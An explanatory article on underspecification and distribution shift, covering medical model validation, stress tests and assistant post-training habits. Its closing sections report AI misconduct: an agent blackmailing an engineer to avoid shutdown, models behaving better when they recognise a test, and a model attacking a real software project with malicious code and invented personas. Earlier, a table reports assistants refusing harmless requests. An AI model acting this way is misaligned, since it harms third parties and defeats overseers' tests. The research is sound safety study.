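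The 1,000 predictors were not perfectly interchangeable even for British people, because the clustering rule accepted variants whose squared correlation with the index variant was as low as 0.5, and some choices therefore lost useful information. The non-British group also combined everyone outside the researchers' genetic boundary, so its average cannot show which ancestries the choice of variants affects most.

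According to D'Amour and colleagues, people of European ancestry make up more than three quarters of the participants in widely used genetic studies but less than a quarter of the world's population. *Polygenic prediction of coronary heart disease among 130,000 Mexican adults* compared eight existing genetic risk scores in people whose ancestry was on average 67% Indigenous American. Depending on which score was used, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5% to 29% higher odds of heart disease.

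This parallels the eye-pressure experiment only loosely, because the eight scores used from 44 to about 6.5 million variants and so differed in much more than an arbitrary choice between similar variants. Still, scores developed with data from several ancestries did better in the Mexican population than those developed mainly with European data, which supports collecting data from the populations where doctors will use a score.

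## Testing a medical model before it reaches a new hospital

The retinal experiment needed labelled data from an unfamiliar camera type, and the genetic experiment needed labelled data from people outside the British group. A hospital that plans to install a model often has little data of this kind. Suppose a disease affects 2% of patients and the hospital wants to check that the model finds 90% of cases. Even 2,500 patients with known diagnoses would include only about 50 cases, so the measured detection rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

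Researchers have proposed several tests, which differ in what they need from the new setting:

| Test | Needed from the new setting |
|---|---|
| External validation | Patients with known diagnoses |
| Counterfactual images | Images from the new scanner or patient group, without diagnoses |
| Reweighted records | Nothing, if the existing records come from several sources |
| Diagnosis of a shift | Patients with known outcomes, to compare with those at the old hospital |

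### External validation

External validation is the most direct test, because it measures how well a model performs on patients from outside the training population. Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained six glaucoma models on four public collections of retinal photographs and tested each model on the collections it had not seen. One pipeline, which combined a neural network with hand-designed image features, had an average AUC of 0.897 within a collection and 0.580 across collections. The researchers concluded that none of the six models was ready for a new site without local validation or recalibration. Recalibration alone would not be enough for the pipeline with an AUC of 0.580, because it does not change the AUC.

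Results in radiology look better. According to *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), most external AUCs were 0.90 or higher, although calibration and specificity (the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears) often got worse. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites an earlier review in which 81% of external validations showed a decline and about a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. About half of all scores would fall by chance even if nothing had changed, which makes the 81% less alarming, but the larger losses are harder to dismiss.

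A good external score applies only to the predictor and place tested. That place may not be new, since data from a later period also count as external. If the later data come from the same hospital, its scanners and routines may be unchanged, and so may any spurious cues. A model with a better average score can also do worse for some patients, as happened with chest X-rays.

External validation can separate structural misalignment from underspecification if developers test several copies of a model that were trained from different seeds and have equal held-out scores. The four retinal copies tested on Messidor-2 shared a large drop in performance and differed from each other by a smaller amount, which suggested that both problems were present. A developer who tests only one copy can measure the drop but cannot tell how much of it another seed would have avoided.

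Reporting guidelines make it easier to judge what a validation covered. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items for studies of clinical prediction models. Researchers should identify differences between the development and evaluation data in healthcare setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors. They should also compare the distributions of important predictors, give confidence intervals for performance, and include results for key subgroups. If they examined how performance varied between hospitals, they should report the results.

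These are rules for reporting, and Collins and colleagues state that the rules do not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A study can therefore comply without externally validating the model or retraining it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items in an older checklist. The additions cover how researchers handled their datasets, evaluated the AI test, and addressed bias and fairness.

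External validation remains rare in some fields. Ganeshan and Magesh (2026), in *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, found it in 12 of 69 studies (17%). Only 3 of the 69 used prospective validation, which follows new patients as they arrive. Forty reported a fixed random seed, but that doesn't show what predictors other seeds would have produced.

### Changing the scanner in an image

If a hospital cannot supply enough labelled patient data, developers can alter the images they already have. In 2021, Eche and colleagues called for computational stress tests in radiology. They proposed modifying images or dividing test sets into subgroups, which are the shifted and stratified tests described earlier. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* describes such a test on a model that had won a 2017 contest for estimating children's bone age from X-rays. The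 results made the researchers question how the model would perform in practice.

Most such tests make simple changes, for example to brightness or contrast. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, point out that developers already make similar changes to training images, so a model can pass these tests and still fail on a real scanner. They instead trained a generative model to produce a version of each image as if it came from another scanner, or from a patient of the other recorded sex. The generator works in two steps:

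z = encode(x, s)

x′ = decode(z, s′)

Here x is the original image, s is its recorded scanner, and z is a set of numbers that describes everything else in the image. The generator keeps z, replaces s with the new scanner s′, and produces a new image x′. Ideally, x′ is the image the new scanner would have recorded of the same chest, so the original diagnosis still applies.

Stammel and colleagues tested this on pneumonia classifiers, using a collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays from two makes of scanner, Philips and IDC. They trained classifiers on images from one make and tested them on the other, and did the same with men and women. Each experiment used 18 classifiers, covering three types of network with three seeds each. To isolate the change in the images, they matched the real test patients to the original ones by age group and pneumonia status. They ran a similar experiment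 on mammograms, with classifiers that graded breast density.

The forecasts were right about the direction of the change for every classifier in the scanner experiment, for 83% (presumably 15 of 18) in the experiment on recorded sex, and for 96% of the mammogram results. Random guessing would get at least 15 of 18 right only about 0.4% of the time, but the classifiers shared training data and test images, so the evidence is weaker than 18 independent trials would be.

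The next table compares the forecasts with five simple alterations. Each error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the forecast change in a classifier's score and the real change. The score is average precision, which combines precision and recall, for the X-rays and AUC for the mammograms.

| Real images | Error with generated images | Error with the best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|
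| X-rays of men | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| X-rays of women | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| X-rays from IDC scanners | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| X-rays from Philips scanners | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The comparison gives the simple alterations an advantage, because it uses the best one in each row, and a developer would not know in advance which one that was. When the researchers changed scanner and sex together, the generated images had the lowest error in all four combinations. The generated images were least useful for the Senograph 2000D, where they greatly understated the loss.

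A developer choosing between classifiers needs to know whether the forecasts rank them correctly. Stammel and colleagues report Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the forecasts order every pair of results correctly and 0 if they order as many pairs wrongly as correctly. For scanners, τ was 0.49. The 18 results form 153 pairs, of which 81 compare a classifier tested on Philips images with one tested on IDC images. Scores generally fell on Philips and rose on IDC, so forecasts that captured only this difference would order all 81 correctly. If they ordered the other 72 at random, τ would be about 81/153 = 0.53, slightly above the reported value.

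The scanner forecasts therefore seem to have identified the harder scanner without ranking the classifiers on it. The experiment on recorded sex gave better evidence of ranking, with a τ of 0.70. Even if all 81 pairs between the two groups were in the right order, τ within the groups would have to average at least 0.36 to produce that result. Differences between types of network could still explain part of the within-group agreement, so the experiment does not establish that the method can rank copies that differ only in their seed.

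Counterfactual images could separate the two failures in the same way as external validation, but only if the forecast errors were smaller than the differences between the copies, and the errors in the table reach three points. A drop in performance across all the copies would also be ambiguous, because a flaw in the generated images could cause it.

### Spurious cues in the generator

The generator is trained on hospital data and can learn the same spurious cues as the classifier. In the test data, 6.1% of the Philips X-rays showed pneumonia but only 2.0% of the IDC ones. The generator never receives the diagnosis, so it could learn that faint signs of pneumonia are part of how a Philips image looks and add them to a healthy patient's X-ray, which would still be labeled "healthy". Stammel and colleagues similarly warn that changing recorded sex may also change shortcut cues and details of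 how staff took the image.

The opposite error is possible too. If the generator treats a chest tube as part of the patient, it will keep the tube when it changes the scanner, and a classifier that relies on tubes will pass the test. A radiologist could check whether the images look plausible, but might not notice a faint cue that a network can use.

The method also needs examples of the new setting. Stammel and colleagues trained the generator on images from every scanner and group they later simulated, although not on the test patients. The method reduces the need for diagnoses, but a hospital whose scanner isn't in the generator's training data cannot use it.

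### Reversing the link between device and diagnosis

Developers with no data from the new hospital can still ask what would happen if a link in their existing data changed. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that read electrical signals from the heart (ECG) or brain (EEG). In each model, a large pretrained network (the encoder), which stays fixed, turns each recording into a list of numbers, and a small linear classifier (the head) uses them to predict the diagnosis.

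Suppose 1,000 ECGs come from two devices. Device A recorded 400 normal and 100 abnormal ECGs, and device B recorded 100 normal and 400 abnormal ones. A head could score well partly by recognising the device. To test for this, the researchers reverse the link by giving each held-out record a weight:

ωᵢ ∝ π(yᵢ, uᵢ) / p̂(yᵢ, uᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the diagnosis, uᵢ is the device, p̂ is the share of held-out records with that combination of diagnosis and device, and π is the share wanted in the test. In the example, records from the two large groups get a weight of 100/400 = 0.25, and records from the two small groups get a weight of 400/100 = 4. Device A now has a weighted total of 100 normal and 400 abnormal ECGs. Half of all records are still normal and half still come from each device, so the weighting changes only the link between device and diagnosis.

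The weights make the estimate less precise. With these weights, 1,000 records carry about as much information as 308 equally weighted ones. If device B had recorded no normal ECGs, there would be none to weight and the test would be impossible. This is the lack of positivity described earlier.

A head's AUC could also change for an innocent reason, for example because normal ECGs from device B are harder to read. Mussabayeva and colleagues therefore fit a second head, the control, on training data weighted so that device and diagnosis are independent. For each head they compute the drop

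D(f) = AUC_aligned(f) − AUC_reversed(f)

where "aligned" means the original link, and then subtract:

G = D(exposed head) − D(control head)

The excess vulnerability, G, is the exposed head's drop minus the control's drop. If the exposed head falls from 0.90 to 0.75 and the control from 0.85 to 0.83, G is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13.

When G is clearly above zero, the researchers find the part of the encoder's output that carries the device signal and try removing it. They accept this repair only if it lowers G more than removing random parts of the same size does, and only slightly reduces ordinary performance. AUC may fall by at most 0.02 for EEG and 0.01 for ECG, even at the lower end of the 95% margin of error.

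| Model tested | G before | G after | Change in ordinary AUC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, encoder trained on the diagnosis only | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | Repair accepted |
| EEG, encoder also trained to reconstruct signals | 0.225 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Repair accepted |
| ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Repair accepted |
| ECGFounder, devices barely linked to diagnosis | 0.00007 | not tested | not tested | No reliance found |
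| CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Repair refused |

The EEG experiments test the method on a case where the answer is known. The researchers had three versions of every recording, each measured against a different electrical reference, and deliberately linked one reference to abnormal results. Switching the reference changed the exposed head's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control.

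The ECG results are harder to interpret because they come from 8,888 real records, in which 82% of one device's ECGs were normal, compared with 29% of the other's. Staff also used the devices at different times and on different kinds of patients. A head that used only age, sex and recording year had a G of 0.061, so much of the "device" signal probably reflects the mix of patients. This may be why the repair for CLEF-Small also removed information about the diagnosis.

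A simpler audit is to test whether the device can be predicted from the encoder's output, much as Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. Mussabayeva and colleagues found that this test doesn't reliably show what the head uses. Within each diagnosis, the device was easier to predict from ECGFounder's output than from CLEF-Small's (AUC 0.96 against 0.90), yet the head on CLEF-Small was more than twice as vulnerable as the head on ECGFounder.

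The aligned scores can distinguish underspecification from structural misalignment, but G alone cannot. In the example above, ignoring the device lowers the score on the original mix from 0.90 to 0.85, which points to structural misalignment. If both heads had scored 0.90, the pipeline would be underspecified. The weighting also makes the control harder to fit, so a small gap is weak evidence. For ECGFounder, Mussabayeva and colleagues report that the repair removed an advantage the head had under the original link, which points to structural misalignment.

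To measure underspecification from the encoder, developers would have to repeat the audit on several copies of it. The EEG experiments did this with five seeds for each training method, and the repair brought G close to zero every time. The ECG experiments used one published copy of each encoder. In both cases, an accepted repair covers only the link the researchers tested, and a device that isn't in the records could still cause a failure.

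### Finding which patients lose accuracy

Once a hospital has some patients with known outcomes, it can ask who is affected and why. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a set of statistical tests called SHIFT for this. Let Z₀(x) be a predictor's expected loss for patients with features x at the old hospital, and Z₁(x) the same at the new one. For a subgroup A, the change in average loss splits into two parts:

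E₁[loss | A] − E₀[loss | A] = (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A]

The first part is the effect of covariate shift, where the new hospital has more patients of a kind the predictor already handled badly. The second is the effect of a change in the relation between features and outcome, which Singh and colleagues call outcome shift.

Suppose the predictor was wrong for 30% of frequent visitors to the old hospital and 10% of other patients. Frequent visitors made up 20% of patients there, so the overall error rate was 14%. At the new hospital, frequent visitors make up half of patients, which would raise the error rate to 20% if nothing else changed. If the predictor is also wrong for 40% of frequent visitors there, the error rate is 25%. Covariate shift accounts for 6 percentage points of the 11-point increase, and outcome shift accounts for 5.

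SHIFT first tests whether either kind of shift has raised the loss by more than a tolerance τ in any subgroup above a minimum size. Experts choose both limits beforehand so that the tests do not flag trivial changes. The method uses one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it, which guards against chance patterns.

If the first stage finds a problem, the second tests whether a shift in one variable, or a small set of variables, could explain it. The null hypothesis is that the shift does explain the problem, and the method keeps every explanation it cannot reject. With a small dataset, it can therefore keep several wrong explanations, which someone then has to investigate.

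Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge. They trained it at an academic hospital and moved it to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who cannot pay. The datasets had 7,468 and 6,515 records with 27 features. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients.

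The tests detected both covariate and outcome shift, and the number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both. This suggested that the variable meant something different at the two hospitals. The researchers checked and found that the hospitals had extracted the number from their records differently. After they corrected this, the covariate test no longer detected a significant loss in any subgroup.

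SHIFT describes its subgroups by patient features, so a hospital can recognise the people affected, which was not possible with the hidden subsets of chest X-rays. But in simulations with 8,000 records from each setting, it detected a harmful outcome shift in only 56% of trials, compared with 94% for a harmful covariate shift. A negative result from a smaller hospital would be weak evidence that no harmful shift exists.

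Developers cannot tell which kind of failure occurred from the kind of shift alone. In the colour-and-shape example, SHIFT should report an outcome shift whether colour was the better cue in training or only tied with shape. A covariate shift is also ambiguous, because the new patients may be harder for every predictor or only for the copy under test. To find out, developers can run SHIFT on several copies with equal held-out scores and compare how much accuracy each one loses in the same subgroup.

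## Image, text and speech models put to the test

Photographs and text are easier to collect than patient records, so researchers can compare more copies of a model on larger test sets. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures.

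They then ran every copy on two stress tests. ImageNet-C contains damaged versions of the held-out photographs, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
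| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Test-set noise cannot explain the spread on pixelated pictures. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, so at an accuracy of 19.7% noise could produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000), or about 0.18 percentage points. The ObjectNet result is weaker, because few developers would worry about a difference of half a point. The copies still differ on ObjectNet by more than chance would produce, as Jordan's variance estimates later confirmed for other networks.

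All 50 ResNet copies also did badly on pixelated pictures. Their average accuracy fell by 56 points, so choosing the best seed would recover very little of the loss. BiT, a larger model trained on more data, lost much less on average, but its copies varied more than the ResNet copies on low-contrast pictures, so the extra size and data did not remove the ambiguity.

The language experiments used BERT, a common starting point for text classifiers in 2020. D'Amour and colleagues trained it from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each of the five networks 20 times. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on ordinary test pairs. A stress test called HANS checks whether a model takes the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer"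 and "the lawyer thanked the judge" share all their words, but neither follows from the other. Accuracy varied far more on HANS than on the ordinary pairs, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.07. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was somewhat more correlated with performance on text with spelling mistakes (about 0.4).

Another task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All the copies were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time, but they relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees. The correlation between a copy's preference for "she" or "he" and the real share of women in an occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a slightly narrower range, 0.31 to 0.55, across entirely different types of model.

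Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tended to resemble each other, especially in the pronoun task. Most developers download one pretrained network and vary only the fine-tuning, so they never see how much results differ between pretrained networks.

### Speech recognition

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* applies the same idea to a modern speech recogniser, citing D'Amour and colleagues and using their term. The six copies described earlier, whose word error rates differed by 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks and 8.57 on volunteers' recordings, were versions of Granite-Speech-2B. In this model, one network processes the sound, a small connecting network condenses the result, and a language model writes the transcript. The researchers fine-tuned only the connecting network and some small additions to the language model, on 460 hours of audiobooks. Every copy started from identical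 weights, so the seed affected only the order of the recordings and dropout. Such a wide spread is surprising without random starting weights, which would normally add to it.

The study tested several less interesting explanations:

- *A badly trained copy.* As mentioned earlier, none of the six had trained badly. In fact, the copy with the fewest errors on the audiobooks made the most on the volunteers' recordings. With differences of a few hundredths of a point, that reversal may itself be luck.
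- *Harder recordings.* Scores usually vary more on difficult material. As a share of the average error rate, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% on clear audiobooks, 4.7% on difficult audiobooks and 18.6% on the volunteers' recordings. Difficulty therefore seems to account for only part of the increase.
- *The choice of test recordings.* Besides enlarging the accent test set, the researchers checked whether several clips from one speaker had made the results look too certain. Resampling whole speakers instead of single clips changed the margins of error by 4% or less.
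- *Dropout.* With dropout switched off, four retrained copies kept 78% of the original standard deviation on the study's main measure and 92% to 96% on three others. The order of the recordings is the likeliest remaining cause, although small irregularities in how the hardware adds numbers could also contribute.

The study mainly measured how unequally each copy treated different groups of speakers, by dividing the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates by the overall error rate. Black speakers had the highest error rate in every version of the model. Their error rates spanned 4.68 points across the six copies, while a study of one copy would normally report a margin of error 1.76 points wide.

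A copy that makes more mistakes overall can also look less fair, so the researchers removed the variance between seeds that overall accuracy could explain. This left 81% of the variance for ethnicity but only 4% for accents. The copies do differ on accents, but overall accuracy explains nearly all of that difference.

The study compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the sound before the language model receives it. Across nine runs (three seeds at each of three compression levels), the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression accounted for about 90%. The difference between two systems trained once each would have to be greater than 0.30 on the ethnicity measure to exceed what a change of seed can produce.

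A version whose language model was four times as large showed the same pattern. Three copies differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on the volunteers' recordings. Three copies tend to span a narrower range than six. After allowing for that, the spread is about half that of the smaller model.

Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clear audiobooks increased the spread between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Going from 460 to 960 hours, with more difficult recordings added, reduced the spread on most measures. This is consistent with the idea that varied data narrow the choice between rules while more of the same data do not, but the experiment meant to separate variety from quantity was inconclusive.

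A simpler problem arises when seeds change the ordinary score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used three seeds to fine-tune copies of a language model to reason in Greek. The copies scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the study's own benchmark, and the lowest-scoring one failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions. All three reasoned in Greek, as the training intended. This is ordinary training instability, not underspecification, because a developer would notice the low score and discard that copy.

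### Accidental patterns in assistants

Developers turn a language model into an assistant through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, write code, refuse harmful requests and so on. They usually assemble the data from many collections, each with its own purpose. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied what else a model learns from such a mixture. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It evidently had the right sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

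To find the source of such habits, the researchers studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers have published all its training data. One collection of about 11,000 examples trains it to reject false claims. Around 250 of these contain a question about when someone invented something he did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is that he did not. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

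A model could fit those 250 examples equally well by rejecting false claims or by rejecting any claim phrased this way. A true claim in the same phrasing would distinguish the two rules. When Murray and colleagues added true examples, or removed some of the false ones, the models rejected fewer true claims but still rejected more than 90% of false ones. The correction barely weakened the behaviour the developers wanted, which is the sign of underspecification described earlier.

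A second habit looks more like structural misalignment. In one collection of mathematics problems used for training, 65% of the answers use SymPy, a piece of algebra software. Tülu 3 has no access to SymPy when people use the model, so it sometimes invents SymPy's output. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of the problems in that collection, but in only 0.07% of those in the other mathematics collections. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often and got more answers wrong. The training answers themselves are wrong for the intended use, so a model that imitated them more closely would have the same fault. The fault persisted after a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers.

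Formatting can also distort a benchmark. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a data-extraction training collection with mostly one-word answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, hardly changed.

Finding such habits is difficult because nobody knows the trigger in advance. The researchers' search program, SURF, needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour. It starts from a long list of prompt features, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and repeats four steps:

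1. Combine up to five features at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them. Do this about 360 times.
2. Send the prompts to the assistant under test.
3. Have another model score each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the unwanted behaviour, and keep the highest-scoring cases.
4. Give each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept cases that contain it, and draw features in proportion to these weights in the next round.

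The table gives the percentage of each search's 75 final cases that really showed the behaviour. The commercial models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

| Assistant | Needless code | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
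| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

These figures measure how easily the search found failures, so 100% does not mean that an assistant refuses every harmless request. But the failures were not flukes of wording, since the failure rate fell only slightly and usually stayed in the tens of percent when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled many responses.

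Murray and colleagues use "underspecification" in a slightly different sense, without citing D'Amour and colleagues. They mean that post-training data show that a behaviour should occur but seldom show where it should stop. Their main experiments vary the data and not the seed, so they show which rules the data permit, but not whether two copies of a model with equal scores would learn different rules.

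### Planted patterns and earlier training

When researchers trace a model's habit back through published data, some doubt remains about its cause. They can avoid this by planting the pattern in the training data themselves, as Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did with three sizes of Llama model in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. In some training sets, good answers contained an irrelevant feature, such as a date, that bad answers lacked. In others, good answers covered only a narrow range, such as arithmetic problems whose answers all lie between 1 and 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples.

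Accuracy fell sharply when nearly all the good answers to questions about a document were "no answer", but in arithmetic it barely changed and sometimes rose. Models that learned by imitating good answers did better on several of the document tasks than models that learned by comparing good and bad answers (roughly 40% to 48% correct, against 30% to 34%), but worse in arithmetic.

Even at the 90% level, one example in ten lacked the pattern, so the data still contained some evidence against relying on it. That may be one reason the damage was often small. Shuieh and colleagues evaluated 162 models, one for each combination of size, dataset, method and level, so their results don't show how much scores would vary with a new seed. The advantage of imitation on document questions recurred across datasets, so it is unlikely to be luck, but a difference of a few points between two individual models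 means little. Shuieh and colleagues describe the problem as one of spurious correlations.

When the post-training data are consistent with more than one behaviour, earlier training can determine which one a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an assistant should behave, then fine-tuned them on good behaviour as usual. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The BERT copies' reliance on stereotypes similarly came partly from pretraining, although their seeds, unlike the documents, were not chosen for their effect.

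### Misleading cues in pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have training data so large and varied that nobody can list the spurious cues in them. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o itself and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that a spurious cue seemed to explain. In one kind of error, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

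For each of the 194 cues, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept a cue if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more, which left 124 cues. With only ten pictures of each kind, some of these may have passed by chance. A model that was really 70% accurate with or without the cue would show a drop that large about 11% of the time, and at least one of three such models would do so about 30% of the time. At that rate, about 57 of the 194 cues would have passed by chance alone, well short of the 124 that did.

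Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. On the 124 original pictures, the best two were right 37.9% of the time, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. This understates the models' ability, because the researchers had selected pictures that GPT-4o got wrong, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, though they were also selected for difficulty. On those with the cue, the best score was 51.5%, while the same models answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly.

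Warning a model about misleading cues helped. GPT-4o rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original pictures, and lost only about two points on ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on generated pictures helped much more, even for kinds of cue that were absent from the fine-tuning data, but it made the models worse at ordinary questions:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original pictures with unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
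|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, none | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, cues and ordinary pictures | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, none | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, pictures with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, cues and ordinary pictures | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, and that they lost accuracy elsewhere because shortcuts are useful on ordinary pictures. An umbrella usually means rain, so a model that ignores it loses useful information, as in structural misalignment. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to avoid obvious answers, since these were wrong in every fine-tuning picture with a cue. Doing so would raise accuracy in the first column and lower it in the second. Mixing in ordinary pictures should discourage that rule, and the loss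 of accuracy did shrink, but it didn't disappear.

The study discusses spurious correlations, and its link to the two failures is only an analogy. Nobody can say how the best predictor for a web-sized training set would treat an umbrella, and the 15 models differ in far more than their random seeds.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train away bad behaviour found in an Anthropic stress test. In the test, Claude acted as an agent in a fictional company and could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the assistant acted as it did, the rate fell to about 3%, and with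 roughly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits covering other situations. The stress test had in effect become a validation set. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

The researchers then tried quite different data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. With about 1/28 as much data, the rate on the original test fell to the same level, and this model also did better on the wider audit. The quality of the answers was essential. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate rose to 19%.

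The original fault probably came from a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations without tools, whereas the test gave it tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in this unfamiliar setting Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which supports this explanation. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training also substantially reduced the bad behaviour, even though the user's requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help with them.

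This resembles underspecification because the training data lacked the cases that would have settled how the model should act, and because two models with the same test score behaved differently elsewhere. But those two models had learned from deliberately different data, so the result does not show that one pipeline would produce both. Kutasov and colleagues discuss the result in terms of how well training generalises.

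### When a model recognises the test

A retinal classifier's response to a photograph doesn't depend on whether it is being tested, but a language model can detect signs that a scenario is artificial and change its behavior in response. The test then differs from deployment in a way the test's designers did not intend.

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate b_T when it takes a situation for a test and b_R when it takes it for real. Let r be the share of tests that it takes for tests, and r′ the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests. Then

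rate in tests = r b_T + (1 − r) b_R

rate in use = r′ b_T + (1 − r′) b_R

and the difference between them is

(r − r′)(b_T − b_R)

Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2.8%, but its rate in use is about 9.6%. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 2.8% more precisely. Tests that models recognise cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

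The formula also shows that a test remains informative if the model cannot tell tests from real use (r = r′) or if its belief about which one it is in does not affect its behavior (b_T = b_R).

An incident in July 2026 bears on both underspecification and structural misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the model failed at first and then turned to a real software project. It submitted malicious code and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed. In a passage from its technical report, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, AISI reported 19 cases of unsanctioned action on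 the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. AISI also said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

In October 2026, AISI published an investigation of why this had happened. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the method. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They also repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the attack rate.

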